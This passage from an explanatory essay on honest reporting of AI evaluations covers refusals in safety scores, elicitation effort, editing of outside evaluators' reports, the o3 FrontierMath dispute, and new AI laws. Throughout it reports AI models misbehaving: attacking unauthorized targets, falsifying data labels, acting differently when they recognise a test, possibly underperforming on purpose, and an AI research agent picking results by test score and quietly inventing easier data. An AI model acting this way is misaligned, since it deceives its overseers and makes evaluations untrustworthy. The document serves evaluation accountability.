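The other eight changes averaged between 2.05 and 2.94. Most changes to presentation rated higher than changes to data, but smoothing, which alters the data, came second. Blurring the camera's view, which doesn't alter the data, rated much lower. Borkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the most important factor is how a change affects the meaning viewers take from the picture, whichever stage of the work it belongs to. Participants' written comments supported this, and some said they would accept even an added feature if it didn't affect how viewers understood the main data.

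Participants rated every change lower when they imagined that AI had made it, though they ranked the changes in much the same order. Everyone answered the questions about human-made changes first, which may have contributed to the drop. Participants also found AI-enhanced images far less acceptable in research papers (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 4) than in social media posts (2.21). They considered it very important to disclose the use of AI (3.44) and to explain what had changed and why (3.37), and less important to describe the AI process in detail (2.42).

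The study measured experts' opinions, not whether altered pictures misled anyone. It used only one example of each change, and the researchers chose the 15 changes themselves. Context also mattered, as participants accepted color changes to the teapot but objected strongly when AI had recolored a picture of colliding planets in which the colors represented data. A developer's choice of colors for a bar chart is similarly harmless unless the colors show which results the developer measured and which it copied from a rival. Making all the bars blue would then hide that difference.

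## Reporting safety tests, where a low score may be welcome

In most of the cases so far, a higher score made the developer look better, but on safety tests a lower score often does. Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, and a low score can let a company release the model with fewer safeguards. Others measure how often a model misbehaves, and every developer would like that rate to be zero.

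Each way of inflating a score has a counterpart that lowers it. A developer can recheck only the passes for grading errors, look for faulty items only among the tasks the model solved, or test the weakest variant. A rule that is strict in an ordinary test can also be lenient in a safety test. For example, counting cheating as failure denies a model credit it didn't earn, but it also produced the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

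The easiest way to get a low score is to put little effort into elicitation. A developer can give a model poor tools, a short time limit and one attempt, then truthfully report that it failed. The developer hasn't altered a result, just as a microscopist who chooses settings that keep an unwelcome signal from reaching the camera hasn't altered an image.

Developers don't always want a low score, even on a dangerous capability. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company also announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the most serious level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. When a developer both advertises a capability and tests it for danger, readers can compare how it ran the two sets of tests. If it uses its best harness and maximum effort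 for the results it advertises, it should do the same when it tests for danger.

### Refusals

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks that would help someone make a biological weapon. The model solves 10, fails 30 and refuses 60. The developer had decided beforehand that a score of 50% would require stronger safeguards.

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 10/100 = 10% |
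| Left out | 10/40 = 25% |
| Counted as successes | 70/100 = 70% |

Neither 10% nor 25% measures the model's ability. The first figure assumes that the model could have solved none of the 60 tasks it refused, and the second that it would have solved 15 of them. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The test shows only that the model's score without refusals would have been between 10% and 70%, which doesn't answer the question about safeguards.

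Counting refusals as failures works for a product score, but in a safety test the developer needs to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing, because someone may eventually get it to answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives such scores twice, the second time with refusals counted as successes. Four of its biology tests have thresholds that OpenAI set from the performance of human experts:

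| Test | Score | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment moves Astra above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 successes. The difference is the 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. Leaving out those 16 would give 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. A report with only the 63.3% would have suggested that Astra was below it.

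OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment accounts only for ability that refusals might hide. A wrong answer still counts as a failure, although better prompting might have produced a right one. The adjusted scores are also unsuitable for comparing models. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

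OpenAI may retire the last two tests in the table because models may be close to the highest scores those tests can usefully measure. Astra exceeds the threshold on both, so a later report that drops them should say so.

A better way to handle refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to answer requests the released version would refuse. OpenAI did this for its tests of the most severe biological capabilities. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well it could run a simulated covert influence campaign. If a helpful-only version solved 38 of the 100 tasks in the example, 38% would be a much better estimate than any figure in the first table.

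The helpful-only version of a model differs slightly from the original and can do worse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the cautious choice when a high score means danger.

### How hard the testers tried

OpenAI describes its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompts, longer runs or different tools might raise the scores. On one of its cybersecurity tests, which uses 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

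OpenAI put the 5.5% in its launch table beside Astra's 39.0% and gave the 11.5% in a footnote. The low figure made the new model's improvement look bigger, but in a safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have made that model look half as capable as it was.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, a tester who runs it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty. An ordinary score shouldn't be based on the best of fifty attempts, but an attacker can try fifty times, so a safety report should give the chance of at least one success over many attempts as well as the success rate for a single attempt.

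Sometimes a low score is a sign of a bad test. In one test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model sees five candidate proteins and has to identify the one that binds to a target, without knowing that only one does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, far below the threshold of 30%. A model that picked one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so ignorance alone can't explain a zero. The models may have named several candidates, or followed a rule of thumb that the test's designers chose examples to defeat. OpenAI reported finding important limitations when it read the transcripts.

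Outside testers often have too little time for thorough elicitation. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It said this work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said this judgment also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. If METR had written only that its tests found no proof of such an ability, that would have been true, but readers might have thought the tests had ruled it out.

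### The conditions a safety figure must state

A safety figure means little unless the report states which model version the testers used, its effort setting, how many attempts it had, whether safeguards were on, and whether the model appeared to detect that it was being tested.

The effect of safeguards is easy to see in OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, which gave models opportunities to cause harm, such as by making an unauthorized purchase. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. These are the shares of cases with a harmful outcome:

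| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With it, as users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it. Both comparisons are fair, the first for the models and the second for the products. Comparing Sol's 18.8% without the policy to Astra's 3.0% with it would give a ratio of 6.3, which is not a fair comparison of either the models or the products.

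The model version can matter just as much. OpenAI's launch table lists scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on ExploitGym, another test of software attacks. According to a footnote, those scores come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI left the two Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused to answer most of the questions. Leaving them out was fair to Anthropic, since readers could have mistaken a low score for a lack of ability.

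Whether the model recognized the test is the hardest condition to report. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, its measured rate will be 2%. Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes nothing is real may be more careless than in normal use.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often showed this awareness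 and the testing time was so short.

OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

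This is a good check, but it can catch only awareness that a model writes down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) assumes that Astra models often recognize a test without mentioning it. The successor GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, and its scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may be underperforming on purpose, though a small drop could easily have other causes.

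For the 100-task example, a developer could write:

> The released model solved 10 of 100 tasks, failed 30 and refused 60. We ran it once per task at maximum effort, with production safeguards off. A helpful-only version solved 38 tasks on its first attempt and 52 at least once in ten attempts. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 21% of runs. Before testing, we set our threshold at 50 tasks solved within ten attempts, so we treat the model as having crossed it.

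### The 48% and 0% comparison

OpenAI's launch page for Astra, published in September 2026, compares how often two models exceeded their instructions when they faced a very hard or impossible task. According to the page, GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Because the page mentions safeguards only for Sol, a reader could suspect that Astra had its safeguards on. The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison, contrasting Astra with "48% for Sol without safeguards".

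According to the system card, OpenAI tested both models without its system-level safeguards. This applied to the whole group of tests, and the description of this test repeats that cyber safeguards were absent. Both models also faced the same kind of task, and OpenAI compares them at maximum effort.

The test uses some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym. OpenAI added a honeypot, a second target that was easier to break into than the real one but off-limits to the model. It designed the test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. Astra never attacked the honeypot and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

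The launch page's wording was therefore unclear, but it did not exaggerate Astra's advantage. If anything, a reader who thought safeguards had prevented Astra from attacking would give the model too little credit. OpenAI could have been clearer by writing, "With production safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an unauthorized target in 48% of runs on selected, very hard problems, and GPT-6 Astra in none." Clear wording matters partly because some laws penalize false safety statements.

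The launch table gives Sol's rate as 48.2%, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference beside either figure. According to a general note on the launch page, its scores are the maximum at any effort, which can't be literally true of the 48.2% if both figures come from the same runs. OpenAI may have used different runs, or "maximum" may mean the best result, which in this test is the lowest. The 48.2% makes Astra's improvement look smaller than the 55.4% would, so there is no sign that OpenAI chose it to favor the new model.

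Readers also need a sample size to interpret the 0%, and the card's text on this test doesn't give one. Zero attacks in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.3%.

Readers also can't apply the 0% to other situations. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior.

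OpenAI published AISI's results in the same system card. Six days after release, it added a dated clarification that a lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A reader of the full card would understand how narrow the 0% result is, but most people will have seen that figure on the launch page.

### When a developer edits an outside evaluator's report

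Outside evaluators can check a developer's account of its own model, but they often depend on the developer for access and confidential information. In return, the developer usually gets some control over what they publish. METR's reports show several versions of this arrangement:

| Report | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed about the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
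| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off the final text |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

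Anthropic had a different kind of control over METR's text on Opus 5.5, which it printed in its own system card. It could edit the text, but METR had to approve the result. METR (2026) described the same arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

METR's approval means that it stands by the final text, but it doesn't show whether the first draft was blunter or included a finding that was later removed. METR's statement about GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful because it describes what the review changed and who had final say. Neither note is evidence that a developer distorted the findings.

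Developers have good reasons to ask for some edits. An evaluator may have used the wrong model name, misunderstood a setting, or included trade secrets, personal data or dangerous instructions. But a developer cannot legitimately soften a conclusion, remove an unwelcome result or add praise in the evaluator's name. A developer who disagrees with a conclusion can publish a reply under its own name.

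Factual corrections can be harder to judge, because some of them change the conclusion. If a developer says that the evaluator accidentally tested an older model, the evaluator should check this, correct the report if needed, and tell readers who found the error.

METR has marked such changes in several good ways. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences. In the updated version, METR also tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. After an earlier report on an OpenAI model, METR staff member Sato listed some kinds of material left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the redactions had not affected the conclusions or tone.

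Even a short label can help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation it lists "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to stay on good terms with a developer if it needs access to the next model.

A fuller note could read:

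> We wrote this report. The developer reviewed it before publication and requested nine changes. We corrected four factual errors and replaced three confidential settings with "[redacted]". We refused two requests to soften our conclusions. No conclusion or score changed. The developer could have blocked publication of section 3 but did not.

### Withholding details that readers need

Hazardous test questions should stay private, but a developer can nearly always publish the number of questions, the refusals, the threshold and the scores. OpenAI never published its 60 questions on tacit knowledge, but outsiders can recalculate the score for each way of counting refusals.

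Commercial secrets are more difficult because the evidence itself may be confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, but there may also be a safety reason for it if faster competition would leave less time for precautions.

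The loss to readers is still serious. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other readers might draw a different conclusion from evidence this ambiguous, but the public can't check because the evidence is redacted.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, as they would with a visible gap in a transcript.

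METR still criticized the company under the same terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic used its rights to protect information rather than to avoid criticism, although outsiders can't examine the redacted passages. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, could read the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Readers would then no longer have to rely on one organization's interpretation, and no more secrets would be revealed.

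## Investigating a doubtful report and deciding what follows

Outside evaluators check only some reports before publication. Doubts about the rest usually arise later, when someone repeats a test and gets a lower score, or notices that a published number has changed. Rossner's four questions for journal editors begin with a request for the source data and leave motive to universities. The same order suits AI evaluations, with extra steps because outsiders can often repeat the test themselves:

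1. Restate the claim, including the model version and the test conditions.
2. List the processing steps that the report discloses.
3. Reproduce what public information allows.
4. Ask for the raw record.
5. Look for an innocent explanation.
6. Grade the fault.
7. Consider intent.

Considering intent last also has practical advantages. A developer accused of fraud on the first day has little reason to hand over its logs, and people who have publicly accused it find it hard to accept a mundane explanation.

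### The procedure applied to the 500 tasks

Suppose a developer announces a score of 65.2% on the 500 coding tasks and notes in a footnote that the score excludes crashes. As in the earlier example of falsification, the developer has counted 20 real failures as crashes, but nobody outside the company knows this.

The restated claim is that the model passed 65.2% of the tasks on which the software did not crash. The only disclosed step is the exclusion of the tasks on which it did crash, and the footnote omits how many there were.

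An outside tester then runs all 500 tasks without crashes and gets 61.8%. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap of at least 3.4 points would occur by chance about 11% of the time. That is enough reason to question the developer about the gap, but not to accuse them.

The tester should ask specifically for the log and original grade of every excluded run. The developer sends 40 logs. In 20, the software stopped before the model answered, and in the other 20, the model answered and failed.

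All 20 mislabeled runs were failures. An error that affected graded runs at random would have had less than a 1 in 300 million chance of hitting only failures, but a systematic error could produce this pattern. For example, a script that labels every run with an error message as a crash would mislabel many broken programs and few working ones. The tester can check this by running the developer's script on the saved logs. If it produces the same 20 labels, the script probably caused the mislabeling. If it labels those runs as failures, someone changed the labels afterward.

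The published score is wrong either way, and the developer should replace it with 62.5% if crashes are excluded or 60.0% if they count as failures. The next step is to establish who changed the labels and what they knew, and to apply the standards of intent described earlier. A faulty script is an honest error unless someone noticed the fault and published the score anyway.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

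A developer's score can differ greatly from an outsider's without any deceit. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, then measured a score of about 10%.

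Chance can't explain the difference. Epoch AI's private set had 290 problems by then, according to a description reproduced by Our World in Data, so a score of 10% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. But three things had changed since December.

The first was the set of problems, which had grown from 180 to 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Harder new problems could therefore explain only part of the gap.

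The model had changed too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, adjusted for chat and other products. On ARC Prize's own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. This is useful evidence because the same outside organization tested both versions and measured a similar drop on a different test. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly.

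Finally, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview had used more computing per question than the released product allowed. The same pattern appeared with the smaller o3-mini on FrontierMath, where OpenAI reported 32% with a programming tool and Epoch AI measured 11%. A note later added to the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could.

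OpenAI's December announcement included a second score for o3, of 10% or less, but did not explain the conditions behind the two scores well enough for Epoch AI to interpret them. The 25% was probably a real result from a model and settings that customers never got. Reporting it would have been acceptable if OpenAI had disclosed this, which it could have done with a short note at the April release: "The 25% we reported in December came from a preview model with more computing power. The released model scores about 10% in outside tests."

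Both scores also came from a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone investigating the gap in 2025 would have assumed that the answer key was correct.

### The undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public learned this only on the day the company announced o3. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

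Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before the o3 launch. Under the contract, Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but it had not done so consistently.

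Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes an apology from Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, who said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the benchmark's problems. Meyer also quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said OpenAI had deliberately made itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus was right to ask how OpenAI had used the problems, but he drew a conclusion about intent before anyone had tested the released model or seen the logs.

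The verbal agreement did not rule out using the problems to compare versions of a model during development and keep the best one. This inflates the chosen version's score even if the company never trains on the problems. The LessWrong post included a secondhand claim that OpenAI used the problems this way, which is weak evidence.

The 50 reserved problems could help detect contamination, but they were not ready when the dispute began. Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set and had not verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was legitimate. Even a finished set of 50 would detect only a large effect. If a model scores about 25% on the other 250 problems, its score on the 50 would have to differ by roughly 13 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

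Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking, but concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove. They seem right about the secrecy, because readers needed to know that the company reporting the record score had paid for the test and had most of the answers. But the funding doesn't show that the score was false. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it, which readers should have been told in 2024.

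### What an auditor can find in the logs

Asking for the raw record takes time and can start an argument, so it matters how much the record adds. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured this on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two autonomous AI research systems that design experiments, run them, choose which results to pursue and write the paper.

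Machine learning researchers normally build a model with training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the two systems were choosing versions by their test scores instead.

The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen before, in which a program has to discover a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second set with only the test scores reversed, so the candidate that was best on training and validation data appeared worst on the test. Each system chose 200 times from the original set and 200 times from the altered one. A system that ignored test scores would have made similar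 choices from both.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The planted scores influenced both systems, but The AI Scientist v2 much more strongly. Reversing the scores made it choose the worst candidate about half the time, which it had never done before. Neither system relied on the test score alone, or it would have chosen that candidate far more often.

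A reader of the finished paper would see one experiment with a good test score and no sign of the other four. To measure how much this missing information matters, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit projects for four faults: selecting results by test score, choosing unsuitable benchmarks, misusing metrics and letting test data leak into training. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults were rare, so the researchers inserted them by hand.

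With only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. When the fault was selection by test score, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%.

An auditor like this one should not decide cases by itself, but its flags are a reason for a person to read the log. Even with the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of faulty projects overall and wrongly flagged 30.0% of sound ones, though a newer model would probably do better. If 100 out of 1,000 evaluation reports contained a fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound reports, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

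An impossible score can also expose a problem. In another part of the study, the researchers gave the systems data in which they had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. No method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on such data, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It had used a smaller sample or made up an easier dataset, rather than training on the test data, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change.

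### Matching the remedy to the fault

Journals can publish a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalents, but four remedies cover most cases:

| Problem | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The report omits a condition, or a doubt has arisen about the test | A dated note beside the score | Epoch AI's warning about FrontierMath |
| A number or label is wrong, or a comparison is unfair | A corrected table with the old value, the new value and the reason | Anthropic's changes to its BrowseComp scores |
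| The evidence no longer supports the claim | Withdrawal, as prominent as the original claim | OpenAI's retraction of its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro |
| Someone may have knowingly or recklessly changed or omitted results | A formal inquiry by people outside the team | The Bell Labs investigation of Schön |

A note is useful because it can appear before anyone knows the right answer. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned readers that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow after human review. The new version came out a month later. Its changelog reports 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, and links to the old version.

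OpenAI handled changes to its GPT-6 Astra launch page less openly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from September 3 with the version online the next day:

| Figure | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
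| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for the score. All the FrontierMath figures match whole numbers of problems out of 41. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, so the changes look like results from different runs or sources rather than typing errors. OpenAI told Forlini that scores vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of the available models' performance.

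The changes did not all favor OpenAI's new model. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark, and Sol's cybersecurity score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. This mixed pattern is weak evidence of a plan to mislead. But a reader who saw the page on the evening of September 3 would have thought that Sol hallucinated almost five times as often as Astra, compared with about three times in the other versions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common and that companies should report what has changed about the test. One line per change would be enough, such as "September 4: Astra's hallucination rate restored from 2% to 4.2%," followed by the reason.

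Withdrawing a claim is more useful if others can repair the work that depended on it. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified and later SWE-Bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other developers couldn't remove the same tasks and recalculate their old scores. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also cover companies' private benchmarks.

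A formal inquiry is expensive and can harm innocent people, so it needs evidence such as hand-altered labels, a deleted log or an ignored warning, not just a suspicious gap. The investigators should be able to question staff and read the full record, and the developer should publish their findings even if they clear everyone.

### Who can act

The developer can apply every remedy except an independent inquiry, and can do so faster than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from a correction.

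Benchmark owners can refuse to list a result. ARC Prize kept o3's high-effort results off its leaderboard because the model had answered only 37 of 100 tasks on ARC-AGI-1. It was right on 82% of those, but the answers that came back first were also the most accurate. Its score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to about 93%, if every one was right. ARC Prize still published the partial figures, with a warning that they were unrepresentative.

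Conferences and journals can require logs and code with papers, as Luo and colleagues recommend for research done by AI. Large customers can include a right to inspect the raw record in their contracts. Employees are often the first to know about a problem, and some new AI laws protect those who report serious risks.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, observe that AI evaluations lack the supervisors, identity checks and appeals that important human exams have. They propose testing models on secret questions in a sealed environment, with a network of reviewers to enforce the rules. This would prevent many of the problems that investigators have to uncover afterward, but only for companies that agreed to take part.

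### What the new AI laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most advanced AI models, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act applies to a wider range of AI. The rules most relevant to a misleading evaluation are these:

| Law | Relevant rule | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
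|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's after amendments | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers must give the European Commission correct and complete information on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |

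California's law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A misleadingly low score on a biological weapons test could meet that definition, but an inflated coding score normally would not. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so honest error is a defense, as it is under the misconduct rules. Developers may redact the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

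GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state's law did not apply to the hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, and that its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the narrower law a mistake.

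The European Commission has stronger tools for obtaining evidence, since it can demand documents and test a model itself. Its voluntary code of practice also asks developers of the most capable models to send regulators a report with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Random selection addresses the problem of hand-picked examples, but the public doesn't normally see the full report.

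No one appears to have received a public penalty so far under SB 53 or the EU rules for misreporting an evaluation. The clearest precedents come from older consumer protection law.

### Pieces Technologies and Workado

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, at least four of which were using the product.

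Such a low rate is very hard to prove. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a check of 100,000 summaries would have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. The result would also depend on what counted as "severe".

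The company settled in September 2024 without paying a fine and denied wrongdoing. For five years, whenever it advertises a performance figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor assess the product. The required explanation is close to the disclosure recommended earlier for AI evaluations.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, and that independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The 98% may have been a fair result for academic writing, but customers were also using the tool on blog posts and other material.

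The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order did not impose a fine.

Neither case required proof that anyone had meant to deceive. The FTC can act against an advertising claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Consumer law is therefore better suited than misconduct rules to an inflated score in a launch announcement. But it is slow, and a model may be obsolete before a case ends.

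### Why federal misconduct rules seldom apply

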